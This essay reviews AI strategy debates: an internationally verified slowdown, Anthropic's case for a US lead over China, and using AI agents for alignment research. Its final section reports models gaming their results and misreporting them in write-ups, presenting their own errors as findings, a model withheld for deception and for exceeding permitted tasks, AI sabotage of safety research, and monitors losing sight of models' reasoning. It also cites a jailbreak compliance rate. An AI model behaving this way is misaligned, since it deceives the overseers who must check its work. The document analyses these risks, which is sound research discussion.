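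As thezvi points out, growth could be much slower without making the plan less safe. But the benefits are also meant to keep people and governments committed to the agreement. If those benefits were small or came late, a slowdown would have less advantage over a halt.

### A forecast, a wish or a plan

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped criticise and improve drafts of the scenario, thinks readers cannot tell which parts the authors want and which they included to be realistic. In an essay on the plan's "selective optimism", he calls it an optimistic forecast. His main example is the handover to AI. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039 and they hand over control in 2040. Ngo would go much more slowly, because most people would have no time to understand such a change, let alone consent to it. He suggested removing all dates after the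 deal.

Larsen answered that a supplement separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. According to thezvi, the authors would also prefer a slower handover, and a scenario without dates would have drawn even more criticism. But everyone sees the year in the title, and few readers will open a supplement. Alexander also admits that the timing of the last step serves the story, so Ngo's criticism seems right on this point.

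Ngo also objects to the plan's emphasis on a race with China. He expects AI to cause so much political conflict inside both countries that their leaders will become cautious anyway, and he worries that talk of a race will help cause one. Larsen replies that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so a plan that ignored it would make no progress.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to planning this far ahead. The AI Futures Project quotes and answers him in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier thinks governments should keep their options open and let societies find their way by trial and error, with special precautions for a few risks such as engineered diseases. In his view, Plan A would let an elite decide which research is allowed, and would give states tools they could use for repression. He says the plan's checks are designed to catch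 countries that break the agreement, not governments that abuse their powers.

The team replies that Plan A gives people more room for trial and error, because they would have ten more years to study AI and test regulations before superintelligence arrives. Private companies would still work out how to align their models, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous practices. The American government can already see into data centres and pressure companies, and the team argues that publication would spread that power more widely. The team also regrets not separating description from recommendation more clearly.

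The point about time is a good one if superintelligence would otherwise come around 2030. The answer on state power is less convincing. A government that can force its way into a data centre still has to decide to do it, perhaps despite a lawsuit, whereas under Plan A the monitoring equipment would already be running. Publishing research shows the public how companies train AI, but it does not stop officials from misusing what they learn about AI users.

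Krier does not expect a sudden leap to superintelligence, which explains much of his confidence in trial and error. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the same question generally divides the plan's critics from its supporters. In comments quoted by thezvi, he writes that he would side with the critics if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to supporting the plan if he expected superintelligence by 2030. Since he is unsure, he suggests that the two camps agree now on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Both camps could accept this because critics don't expect such events to happen and supporters do. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have often ignored warning signs that they once took seriously.

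### Who settles disagreements

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argues that Plan A is incomplete because it has detailed rules for monitoring compute but none for deciding how countries may use it. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, and American regulators want to ban the method over the objections of their Chinese counterparts. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

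1a3orn argues that international agreements exist to keep the stronger country from automatically winning a dispute. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a settlement procedure for this purpose. Under Plan A, each side could destroy much of the other's compute, but the plan includes no formal step between an angry phone call and that destruction. 1a3orn suspects the omission is deliberate, since any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China.

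One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. The author argued that openness and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even without formal procedures. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure could keep governments from signing, because they would be accepting a definite threat to their economies in return for protection from a danger that still seems vague.

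Keeping the ceiling where it is unless both governments agree to raise it would fill part of the gap. MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China a similar veto. But either country could turn the slowdown into a halt by refusing to raise the ceiling, and the two could still argue over whether a new method broke the existing limit, as they do in the 2031 episode.

1a3orn also doubts that China would want the deal, because the American lead is perhaps eight months and could shrink, and China is ahead in many other industries. The author concedes that the argument for China's interest would be much weaker if China caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to sign.

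Their last disagreement is about privacy. The plan is supposed to keep people's use of AI private, but 1a3orn found that its strongest protection, under which companies store no record of what users ask, would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without it. If people use AI for business, politics and personal advice, governments could read almost everything. The author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse under Plans B, C and D. But they accepted that the United States and China might begin with Plan A and later drop its privacy rules, and had no reliable way to stop this.

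## The case for keeping a national lead

Any agreement on frontier AI depends on China signing and honoring it. People who doubt that China will do this soon often conclude that the United States should stay as far ahead as it can. The fullest recent case for doing so is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. Anthropic thought American models were at least several months ahead of China's. It wants the United States and its allies to widen the gap to 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects AI to be powerful enough to transform the economy and the balance of power.

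### Why a democracy should be ahead

Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else. Anthropic argues that this need has limited their power, and that AI could remove the limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. Better AI would make such systems cheaper and more thorough. China also exports the technology to other governments.

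This is a good reason to fear automated repression, but a weaker reason to expect an American lead to prevent it. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims. China built its surveillance in Xinjiang with technology far weaker than today's frontier models. A two-year lag would probably delay what the Chinese government can do to its own citizens, and would protect people in other countries more than people in China.

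The military argument for keeping a lead is stronger. Anthropic expects that a government could deploy a new AI capability, such as coordinating a swarm of drones, within weeks. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have searched American infrastructure for similar flaws before anyone had repaired them. Anthropic also expects frontier AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would become a lead in other technologies.

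Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that AI will change economies and armies this quickly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites his research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to do so. Electricity changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic's estimate of weeks relies on the drones used in Ukraine, but Ding thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in them. A reader replied that Ding barely considers the possibility that AI will soon improve itself very quickly. The estimate of weeks is more believable for hacking than for most military uses, because an attacker can use a new model without building factories or retraining soldiers. But defenders can use the model too, as Firefox's developers did.

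Supporters of a national lead then argue that the countries that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, most of the world economy runs on American AI. China doesn't get the capabilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set standards. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China sells cheap, good-enough AI to much of the world, gaining influence over the countries that rely on it.

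Ding considers this a false choice because companies already mix American and Chinese technology. The American search company Perplexity, for example, lets subscribers use a Chinese model. He also cites research on Chinese internet infrastructure that casts doubt on whether exporting it makes other governments more repressive.

### Why a wide lead might be safer

Anthropic argues that a close race makes AI more dangerous on both sides. If a rival is a few weeks behind, a company has reason to release a model before finishing its safety tests, and a government has reason not to make it wait. A company that is a year ahead can delay a release by three months and still be ahead.

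The paper's evidence is mostly about Chinese companies. Only three of the thirteen leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. This evidence is a good reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but it doesn't show that American companies would be more careful if China fell further behind.

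Ding isn't convinced that they would be. He cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team knows its own ability but not its rivals'. If cutting corners matters more than ability, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. If ability matters more, adding teams can make it safer. The result concerns the number of competitors rather than the size of the leader's advantage, so it is only indirect evidence against Anthropic's argument. But it suggests that the link between competition and danger is less simple than the paper implies.

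A bigger gap in the argument is competition among American companies. In the good scenario, several of them share the frontier, so each still has rivals close behind. A wide national lead would remove foreign competition as an excuse for haste, but only rules that bind all the American companies would remove the excuse of domestic competition.

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that outside experts be required to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

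Safety rules need not reduce America's lead by much. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that the safety measures people actually propose would affect the race by 1–2%, while America has about ten times as much compute as China. His estimate covers ordinary regulation but not a long pause by one country alone.

### How the United States would keep its lead

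American companies design the most capable AI chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Anthropic considers this the main reason for the American lead. It cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions.

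According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones through talent, evasion of export controls and copying. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The controls do not prevent this because they cover chip sales but not remote use. Other companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for distillation.

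Anthropic therefore wants three kinds of measures:

- **Chips.** The government would spend more on catching smugglers, restrict the use of overseas data centres, and tighten controls on the machines that make chips and on their maintenance.
- **Copying.** Congress would make it clear that this kind of distillation is illegal, and American companies could share information about it with each other and with the government.
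- **Adoption.** The United States would put AI to use faster at home and promote American chips and models abroad, because a country with slightly weaker AI could still come out ahead by using it more.

Whether these measures could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the United States has 11 times China's compute, and China's stock of chips stays the same. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, China would need about 26 months to match current American models. If they cut it 60-fold, the high estimate from MIRI's governance team, China would need only seven months. In both cases, China would catch up sooner if it acquired more chips and later if it could not learn the new algorithms.

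Anthropic responds that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. It expects the advantage of having more compute to grow as AI does more of the research. But many discoveries spread through publications, departing employees and theft, so chip controls alone might not be enough to keep a lead.

Most of these measures slow China down without making American development faster. If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress builds on American progress, then once the government stopped the copying, American companies could slow down somewhat and still keep much of their lead. A person could therefore support all of Anthropic's restrictions without wanting American companies to go as fast as they can.

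The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Anthropic sees little sign that China is succeeding, although the government began investing heavily years before the controls. Ding replies that the harm depends on how soon AI transforms national power. If that happens within two years, China has no time to replace American chips. If it takes ten years or more, the controls may produce an independent Chinese industry that later controls cannot restrict. He notes that Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's new paper is about 2028. A delay of about a year only slightly weakens the case for export controls, but a delay of ten years would weaken it a lot.

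### Situational Awareness and American policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027, and argued that the democracies needed a comfortable lead over China to give them time to make AI safe. *Radical Optionality* summarizes his proposal as saying that the American government would eventually have to ban private companies from working on the most powerful systems and build them itself, in a new Manhattan Project. Anthropic's paper takes much the same view of China but leaves development to private companies.

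The American government also wants to stay ahead, but is more hostile to international rules. According to *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticizes international efforts that would impose "burdensome regulations". The plan tells officials to support approaches to international governance that encourage innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and it promotes exports of American chips and models. The White House has since published a memo on distillation, and a committee of the House of Representatives has unanimously approved a bill to address it.

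Supporters of an American lead disagree about what should come first. Amodei thinks the common aim of spreading American technology around the world treats AI too much like the internet, when AI may matter more than nuclear weapons. Sebastian Mallaby suggests in *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that the winner may be whichever country puts AI to work across its economy, even if the other builds the smartest model. He adds that the government is also trying to calm an anxious public and protect innovation, and that these aims conflict. *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire, argues that America should win by spreading AI widely, and objects to treating Anthropic's corporate interests as the country's own. Anthropic would gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its evidence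 carefully but doesn't make the evidence wrong.

### Dominating, buying time and Plan B

People who want an American lead may want it for very different purposes. Some want the United States to dominate: to keep advancing AI until it has a decisive strategic advantage, then impose its terms on China and everyone else. Under this plan, the United States would have no reason to slow down before it had that advantage.

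Others want a lead because it would allow time for alignment work. A country two years ahead could stop improving its models for eighteen months, work on alignment, and still be in front. This is called burning the lead, and it only works if the leader is willing to let its rival close most of the gap.

In Plan B, the government also attacks its rival's AI projects to gain more time. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes a version in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year and the most capable AI it can still control, then uses that time to have the AI do alignment research. Export controls slow a rival too, and refusing to sell chips is much less likely to start a war than wrecking data centres.

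Anthropic's paper doesn't quite fit any of these. The company rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it proposes neither sabotage nor using up the lead to work on safety. In its good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, whereas a country that slowed down for safety would see its lead shrink. The paper describes the lead as breathing room for setting rules, and leaves open whether American companies would ever use it to slow down.

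Plan B is attractive because it needs no trust between governments. Marsh also prefers it to leaving development to the companies, because he thinks that without government oversight at least one of them would probably rush into building a misaligned superintelligence. But he considers it much worse than an agreement, mainly because he sees no good way for it to end. The United States could try to dominate China, or hand control to AI systems that might be misaligned. China could foresee either and escalate, perhaps to a world war. The two countries could still make a deal, but years of hostility and secret chip production would make it harder to verify than a deal made now.

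David Matolcsi notes in *Pause at least after unipolarity* (2026) that the AI Futures Project's scenarios for Plans B and C both end in war between the two countries, and that the project gives a 40% chance that Plan B or Plan C happens. In the Plan B scenario, the alternative to war is handing power to AI. Matolcsi thinks that without a treaty this would only lead to a later war, perhaps between the AI systems. A fictional scenario is weak evidence of what would happen, but it is telling that people who spent months on the plan could not find a peaceful way out of it.

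### Whether a wide lead would calm China

Anthropic expects a large American lead to deter aggression and give China a reason to cooperate on AI safety, trade and other matters. It supports talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best if the United States were far ahead.

Marsh explains that a wider American lead can make a deal more likely if China is the reluctant side, but less likely if the United States is. A country's willingness to sign depends on what it expects to happen without a deal. If China expects to lose the race, it should want a deal more, but the United States should want one less. Suppose American leaders think a race has a 50% chance of ending well and a deal has a 70% chance, so they should prefer the deal. If tighter export controls raised their estimate for the race to 75%, they would no longer want the deal, however keen China had become. The AI Action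 Plan suggests that the United States is reluctant now. Amodei reports that the Biden administration approached China about the dangers of AI and found little interest, so China may have been reluctant too.

The history of nuclear weapons gives little support to Anthropic's argument. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it failed to get an agreement on controlling the bomb. Serious limits on American and Soviet weapons came decades later, when the two sides were roughly equal. But this is only one case, and the Soviet Union could expect to build its own bomb within a few years, whereas China might not expect to catch up in AI.

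It is uncertain whether that expectation would make China more cautious. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up would be. A country with no hope of catching up might stop racing, but it might also try to stop the leader by other means. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing American marines from the Second World War. If Chinese leaders believe anything like this, they would see a growing two-year lead as a threat to their government's survival, and they would have the most reason to attack before the lead grew further. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that China might even turn to nuclear weapons. That seems unlikely over a modest lead in commercial models, but less so if China thought the United States was about to dominate it permanently.

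### Whether the leader would hold back

A lead helps with safety only if the country that has it is prepared to use it. In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern cites the Manhattan Project as a warning. It was meant to produce the bomb before Hitler got one, but the work continued after it was clear that Germany had no serious project. Nobody had a good plan for what to do once the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union wanted one too. Gwern thinks people who want to win an AI race should have to explain in detail what the winner would do next, and why it would actually do that instead of something easier.

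In *Pause at least after unipolarity*, Matolcsi says he would much rather have a treaty, but thinks that if one country becomes dominant, it should then pause AI development for a long time, perhaps a century. Without a rival, it would have lost its main excuse for continuing. He also thinks that AI systems which only have to keep the peace and prevent anyone from building superintelligence would be much easier to align than a superintelligence. But he expects the country's leaders to be strongly tempted to continue. They would be rich, powerful and popular after their victory, and AI systems trained by people who believe in rapid progress might advise them to keep going.

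Commercial incentives would also discourage companies from using a lead for safety. Amodei puts the commercial value of the next most powerful models in the tens of trillions of dollars. An American company could earn much of that money whether China was two months or two years behind, which is another reason a plan to use a lead for safety would need the binding domestic rules he proposes.

### Amodei's conditions for a slowdown

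Amodei is one of the best-known defenders of an American lead, but he does not reject an agreement in principle. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that people who warned China would jump ahead if America slowed down were "absolutely correct". In *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.* (2026), Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him about a five-year slowdown agreed by both countries. Amodei said that if both could really enforce and verify it, "I would be all for it", even though Anthropic would have to slow down too.

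He thinks an agreement to stop building more powerful models is "not going to happen", because the models could determine which country is the leading world power. In the same interview, he argued that countries give up weapons when the weapons are horrifying and offer only a limited advantage. They banned biological weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union only reduced their nuclear arsenals. He therefore thinks a worldwide treaty to stop AI from helping people build biological weapons is realistic, and that even North Korea might sign it. He also expects some limits on other uses, perhaps including certain drones.

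Amodei's June essay proposes a different route to international rules. It would start with a coalition of democracies that share chips, defend each other and apply common safety standards while denying advanced chips to their adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join once they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. Amodei also accepts that AI may soon become more like nuclear material than like aircraft, and that governments might then need much stricter measures than testing, though he doesn't specify them.

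The policies for keeping a lead may undermine the verification that Amodei would require. Ding points out that tighter chip controls make cooperation with China harder, especially if inspectors would one day need monitoring devices on the chips. Marsh adds that controls encourage smuggling, and inspectors would later have to find every smuggled chip. He is undecided about export controls as a whole, but prefers a version that could help both to keep the lead and to verify an agreement. The United States would restrict the machines for making chips, which would slow China's efforts to produce its own, and would sell China AI chips that can report their location or prove what they are being used for. China would get more compute than Anthropic wants it to have, but both governments would be better prepared to check an agreement if they made one.

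## The case for advancing AI and using it for safety research

A company or country that uses its lead for safety research still has to do enough of it before the lead runs out. Some people think human researchers cannot do this in the time available but AI systems could. They would keep advancing AI until it can do most safety research, then use it to work out how to make stronger systems safe. OpenAI's former superalignment team adopted this plan in 2023. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to run it.

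### Why AI labour might matter so much

Few researchers work on alignment, and new ones take years to train. A company that built an AI able to do the same work could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and each copy could work at all hours and think faster than a person. If the company employed 100 alignment researchers and could run 10,000 copies of an AI as good as any of them, its research staff would grow about a hundredfold.

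AI also becomes more useful for safety research as it improves. Much of what people learn about AI safety may therefore come just before superintelligence, when the most capable systems that people can still control are doing the research. A year of research at that stage could be worth more than many years of it now, which is why some people who fear superintelligence still don't want to halt AI at today's level.

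Supporters add that companies will use AI to speed up capability research in any case, so safety research that still depended on human researchers would keep falling further behind.

All this supports using AI in safety research once it is good enough. It doesn't show that anyone should hurry, since the AI would be just as useful if it arrived five years later. The case for speed depends on a further claim, usually that rivals won't wait.

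### Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety"

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) gives the most careful version of the argument. Carlsmith is a philosopher who now works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in his own name. He uses "AI for AI safety" to mean any strategy that relies mainly on future AI labour to deal with the alignment problem and doesn't need human researchers to make a radical breakthrough first.

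Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, people use safe AI to help make the next generation safe, and that generation then gives them more capable help. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. Carlsmith would accept either, so his proposal is not simply a plan for acceleration.

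He considers alignment research the most important use of AI, but he also has others in mind. AI systems could repair software so that a rogue AI would have fewer computers to break into. They could also design safety tests, forecast which developments are dangerous, invent better ways to monitor chips, or help governments find a deal that both sides would accept.

He hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can greatly improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. In his account, a society that could manage only one year of restraint in total would get the most research for the least danger by using that year within the sweet spot. Before then, people would have to do most of the work themselves, and afterwards they would be relying on systems that could already take over.

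Carlsmith doesn't think this settles when to slow down. A society's capacity for restraint may not be fixed, because governments that practise slowing down early may find it easier later. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards dangerous AI while promising to slow down at the last moment.

The sweet spot might not exist, because AI useful enough for safety research might already be able to take control. It might also be so narrow that developers pass through it in a few weeks. A reader of the essay also objected that each developer has its own most capable system and its own limit to what it can handle safely, and that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within its limit. A careful company could stay in the sweet spot while a rival left it.

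MIRI's leaders reject this approach because they expect AI to be unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment. Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call reliance on AI "an ordering error", since people would have to solve alignment before they could safely use AI to solve it. Carlsmith takes these objections seriously, but he thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on the most powerful tool available before seriously trying to use it.

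### Burning a lead, with numbers

The most practical form of this idea is Plan C in Greenblatt's scheme, in which the leading company uses a lead of a few months to work on safety. Carlsmith writes in a later essay that this is attractive because one cautious company can do it without waiting for anyone else, and without the central control that an international agreement tends to require. But the company gets only as much time as its lead provides. That may not be much if every company is racing, even if their aim is to gain a lead they could use for safety.

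AI could help a leading company do more safety research before its rivals catch up. Suppose a company is six months ahead and has AI that makes safety research ten times faster. If it stops improving its models and works on safety until its rivals catch up, it gets as much done as unaided researchers would in sixty months.

That assumes AI speeds up every part of the work. Some experiments take a fixed time to run, and people may need to read and debate the results before deciding what to do next. Suppose AI cannot speed up half of the work. A project that used to take a month would still need half a month for that part, plus a twentieth of a month for the rest, or 0.55 months. Six months with AI would then produce only about as much research as eleven months without it.

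| Share of the work that AI cannot speed up | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 months | 600 months |
| 10% | 32 months | 55 months |
| 25% | 18 months | 23 months |
| 50% | 11 months | 12 months |

In the bottom row, half the work depends on people or slow experiments, so better AI that makes the rest a hundred times faster instead of ten adds only a month. A company that wanted to use its lead for safety research would do better to find and shorten the slow steps beforehand.

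Measured speed-ups are still modest. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Because the pilot compared two models, the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger. But it tested only one well-defined engineering task, the kind of work where AI tends to do best. A speed-up of 1.8 across all safety research would let researchers do about eleven months of work during a six-month lead.

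The company also has to stop, or nearly stop, its other research. Suppose each month of capability progress requires a month of safety work, both measured at the pace of unaided people. AI makes capability research ten times faster but safety research only 1.8 times faster. If the company does both for six months, capability advances by sixty months' worth and safety by eleven. Safety work would then need another 27 months to catch up, with no capability progress in that time, which is far longer than the lead would last.

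To keep safety research level with capability research, the company could make only eleven months' worth of capability progress during its six-month lead. At ten times the usual speed, that would take about five weeks. The company would then have to stop advancing its models for the remaining five months or so, though it could use the freed chips for more safety research. On these assumptions, safety research would fall behind if the company kept developing at full speed, even if it sincerely put AI to work on safety. If AI sped up safety research more than capability research, the company could keep advancing its models for longer.

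Carlsmith worries that AI will speed up capability research more than safety research, because it may gain the skills for capability research earlier and companies may invest too little in safety. The example also assumes that the lead lasts six months once the company stops, which is optimistic because rivals would have AI to help them catch up.

### Trials of AI as a researcher

The best published evidence for the plan comes from a trial of AI agents doing alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in another model, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to tricks that get around safeguards. An agent worked on one failure at a time, searching the literature, proposing a training method and trying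 it on the model for about thirty minutes on a single chip. It then used the scores on public safety tests to improve the method.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the model's general ability. They also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve the results.

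The trial shows that AI can already carry out a whole cycle of one kind of alignment research. It doesn't show that agents would beat a human team given months, because eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a training method. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public tests for them already exist. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the trial, says that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to look for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones, which is closer to the problem people would face with a superintelligence and harder to score.

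Models have done less well at inventing something new. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether they could match an innovation from a recent human paper they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each tried to invent a better training technique with 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of the human paper's gains, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

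Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their written reasoning showed that they recognised this effect. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly, and Sol's omitted them. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its results. The test covers only one innovation. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

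These agents did badly at capability research with a clear measure of success, while Chen and colleagues' agents did well at alignment research that also had one. Neither trial supports the idea that AI will automate capability research first. The difference in results probably has more to do with difficulty, since Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve on known methods, while these agents had to produce something as good as a strong new paper.

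In November, Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem if they are used to judge research.

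*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round of eleven realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. The two best models scored 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). One mistake came from GPT-6 Astra, which ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human reviewer who missed the error would have formed a false belief about AI.

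Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. Similarly, OpenAI's agents finish many short research tasks, but people still set the direction. Automating work on known, measurable alignment failures therefore looks likely to be practical soon, as Chen and colleagues conclude. Deciding which failures to look for, and whether a method will still work on a much stronger system, takes the kind of judgement that models currently lack.

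### Whether people can check the research

The central objection to the plan is that people would be relying on research by AI systems they don't yet trust to find out which systems they can trust. This objection would remain even if AI became an excellent researcher. Suppose an AI proposes a way to train its successor, and the method passes every available test. The method may be sound, or it may contain a mistake or a flaw that the AI put there deliberately. If people can't tell which, they have little reason to use it on a system that could take over.

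Carlsmith divides the objection into three parts. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. AI systems that seek power may do worse work on safety than on other subjects, because successful safety research would get in their way. And an AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take control. Deliberate sabotage requires an AI with bad intentions. But even without one, bad research can pass review, as the October mistake might have, and people can settle on wrong answers, as Soares fears.

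The usual reply is that checking work is easier than producing it. A mathematician can follow a proof she could not have found, and a reviewer can spot a flawed experiment without knowing how to design a better one. Chen and colleagues use this advantage by judging each method with a public test. They cite a 2026 paper in which Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement is the only check.

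The reply therefore helps more with some tasks than with others. Nobody can test whether a method works on a superintelligence before one exists, so researchers would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, both of which take judgement to assess. Other AI systems could help look for errors, but they might share the same blind spots or cooperate with the system they were checking.

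Checking also takes time, which matters a lot if the lead is short. Epoch's researchers had to check every result the models submitted. If people need one hour to check work that would have taken an unaided researcher five hours, their research can go at most five times faster, however fast the AI is. A six-month lead would then yield no more than thirty months' worth of unaided research.

Supporters also reply that systems below superintelligence are safer to use. A company can confine them, record what they do, and compare several copies' answers to the same question. An AI that tried to sabotage its work would risk being caught, which would give people strong evidence of danger. Researchers could then move up in small steps, with each generation helping to make a slightly stronger one safe. But a flaw they missed in one generation could carry over to the next. Carlsmith also expects that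 precautions alone will eventually stop being enough, and that people will then have to depend on AI systems choosing not to take control.

Recent experience at OpenAI, which is in a close race, gives this reply some support. The company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems found in internal safety tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do.

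The delay was short, though, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November. The tests could reveal only misbehaviour that the model showed while OpenAI was monitoring it. Decisions about release may also do little to limit a company's internal use of a model, which would include automated safety research.

People could judge a model with more confidence if they could see why it acts as it does. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from the model's internal activity. On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team explained that trying to understand models completely had proved difficult, and that it had moved towards work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, and the team also investigates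 what models were "thinking" when they misbehaved. But it does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had described a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

Anthropic's team has a particular reason to hurry. Much of today's monitoring depends on reading models' written reasoning, which is how Epoch's researchers learned that the models knew they were inflating their scores. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues and interpretability doesn't improve quickly, people will lose some of their ability to supervise AIs that do research at about the time those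 AIs become very useful.

### The same labour, with more time

A negotiated slowdown also relies on AI labour. Under Plan A, AI advances to the level of top human experts and development then pauses for five years, which keeps AI in Carlsmith's "sweet spot" for that time. Defenders of Plan A and Plan C can therefore agree that AI should do most alignment research. They disagree about how much time that research needs, and about whether anyone can get more time than a company's lead provides.

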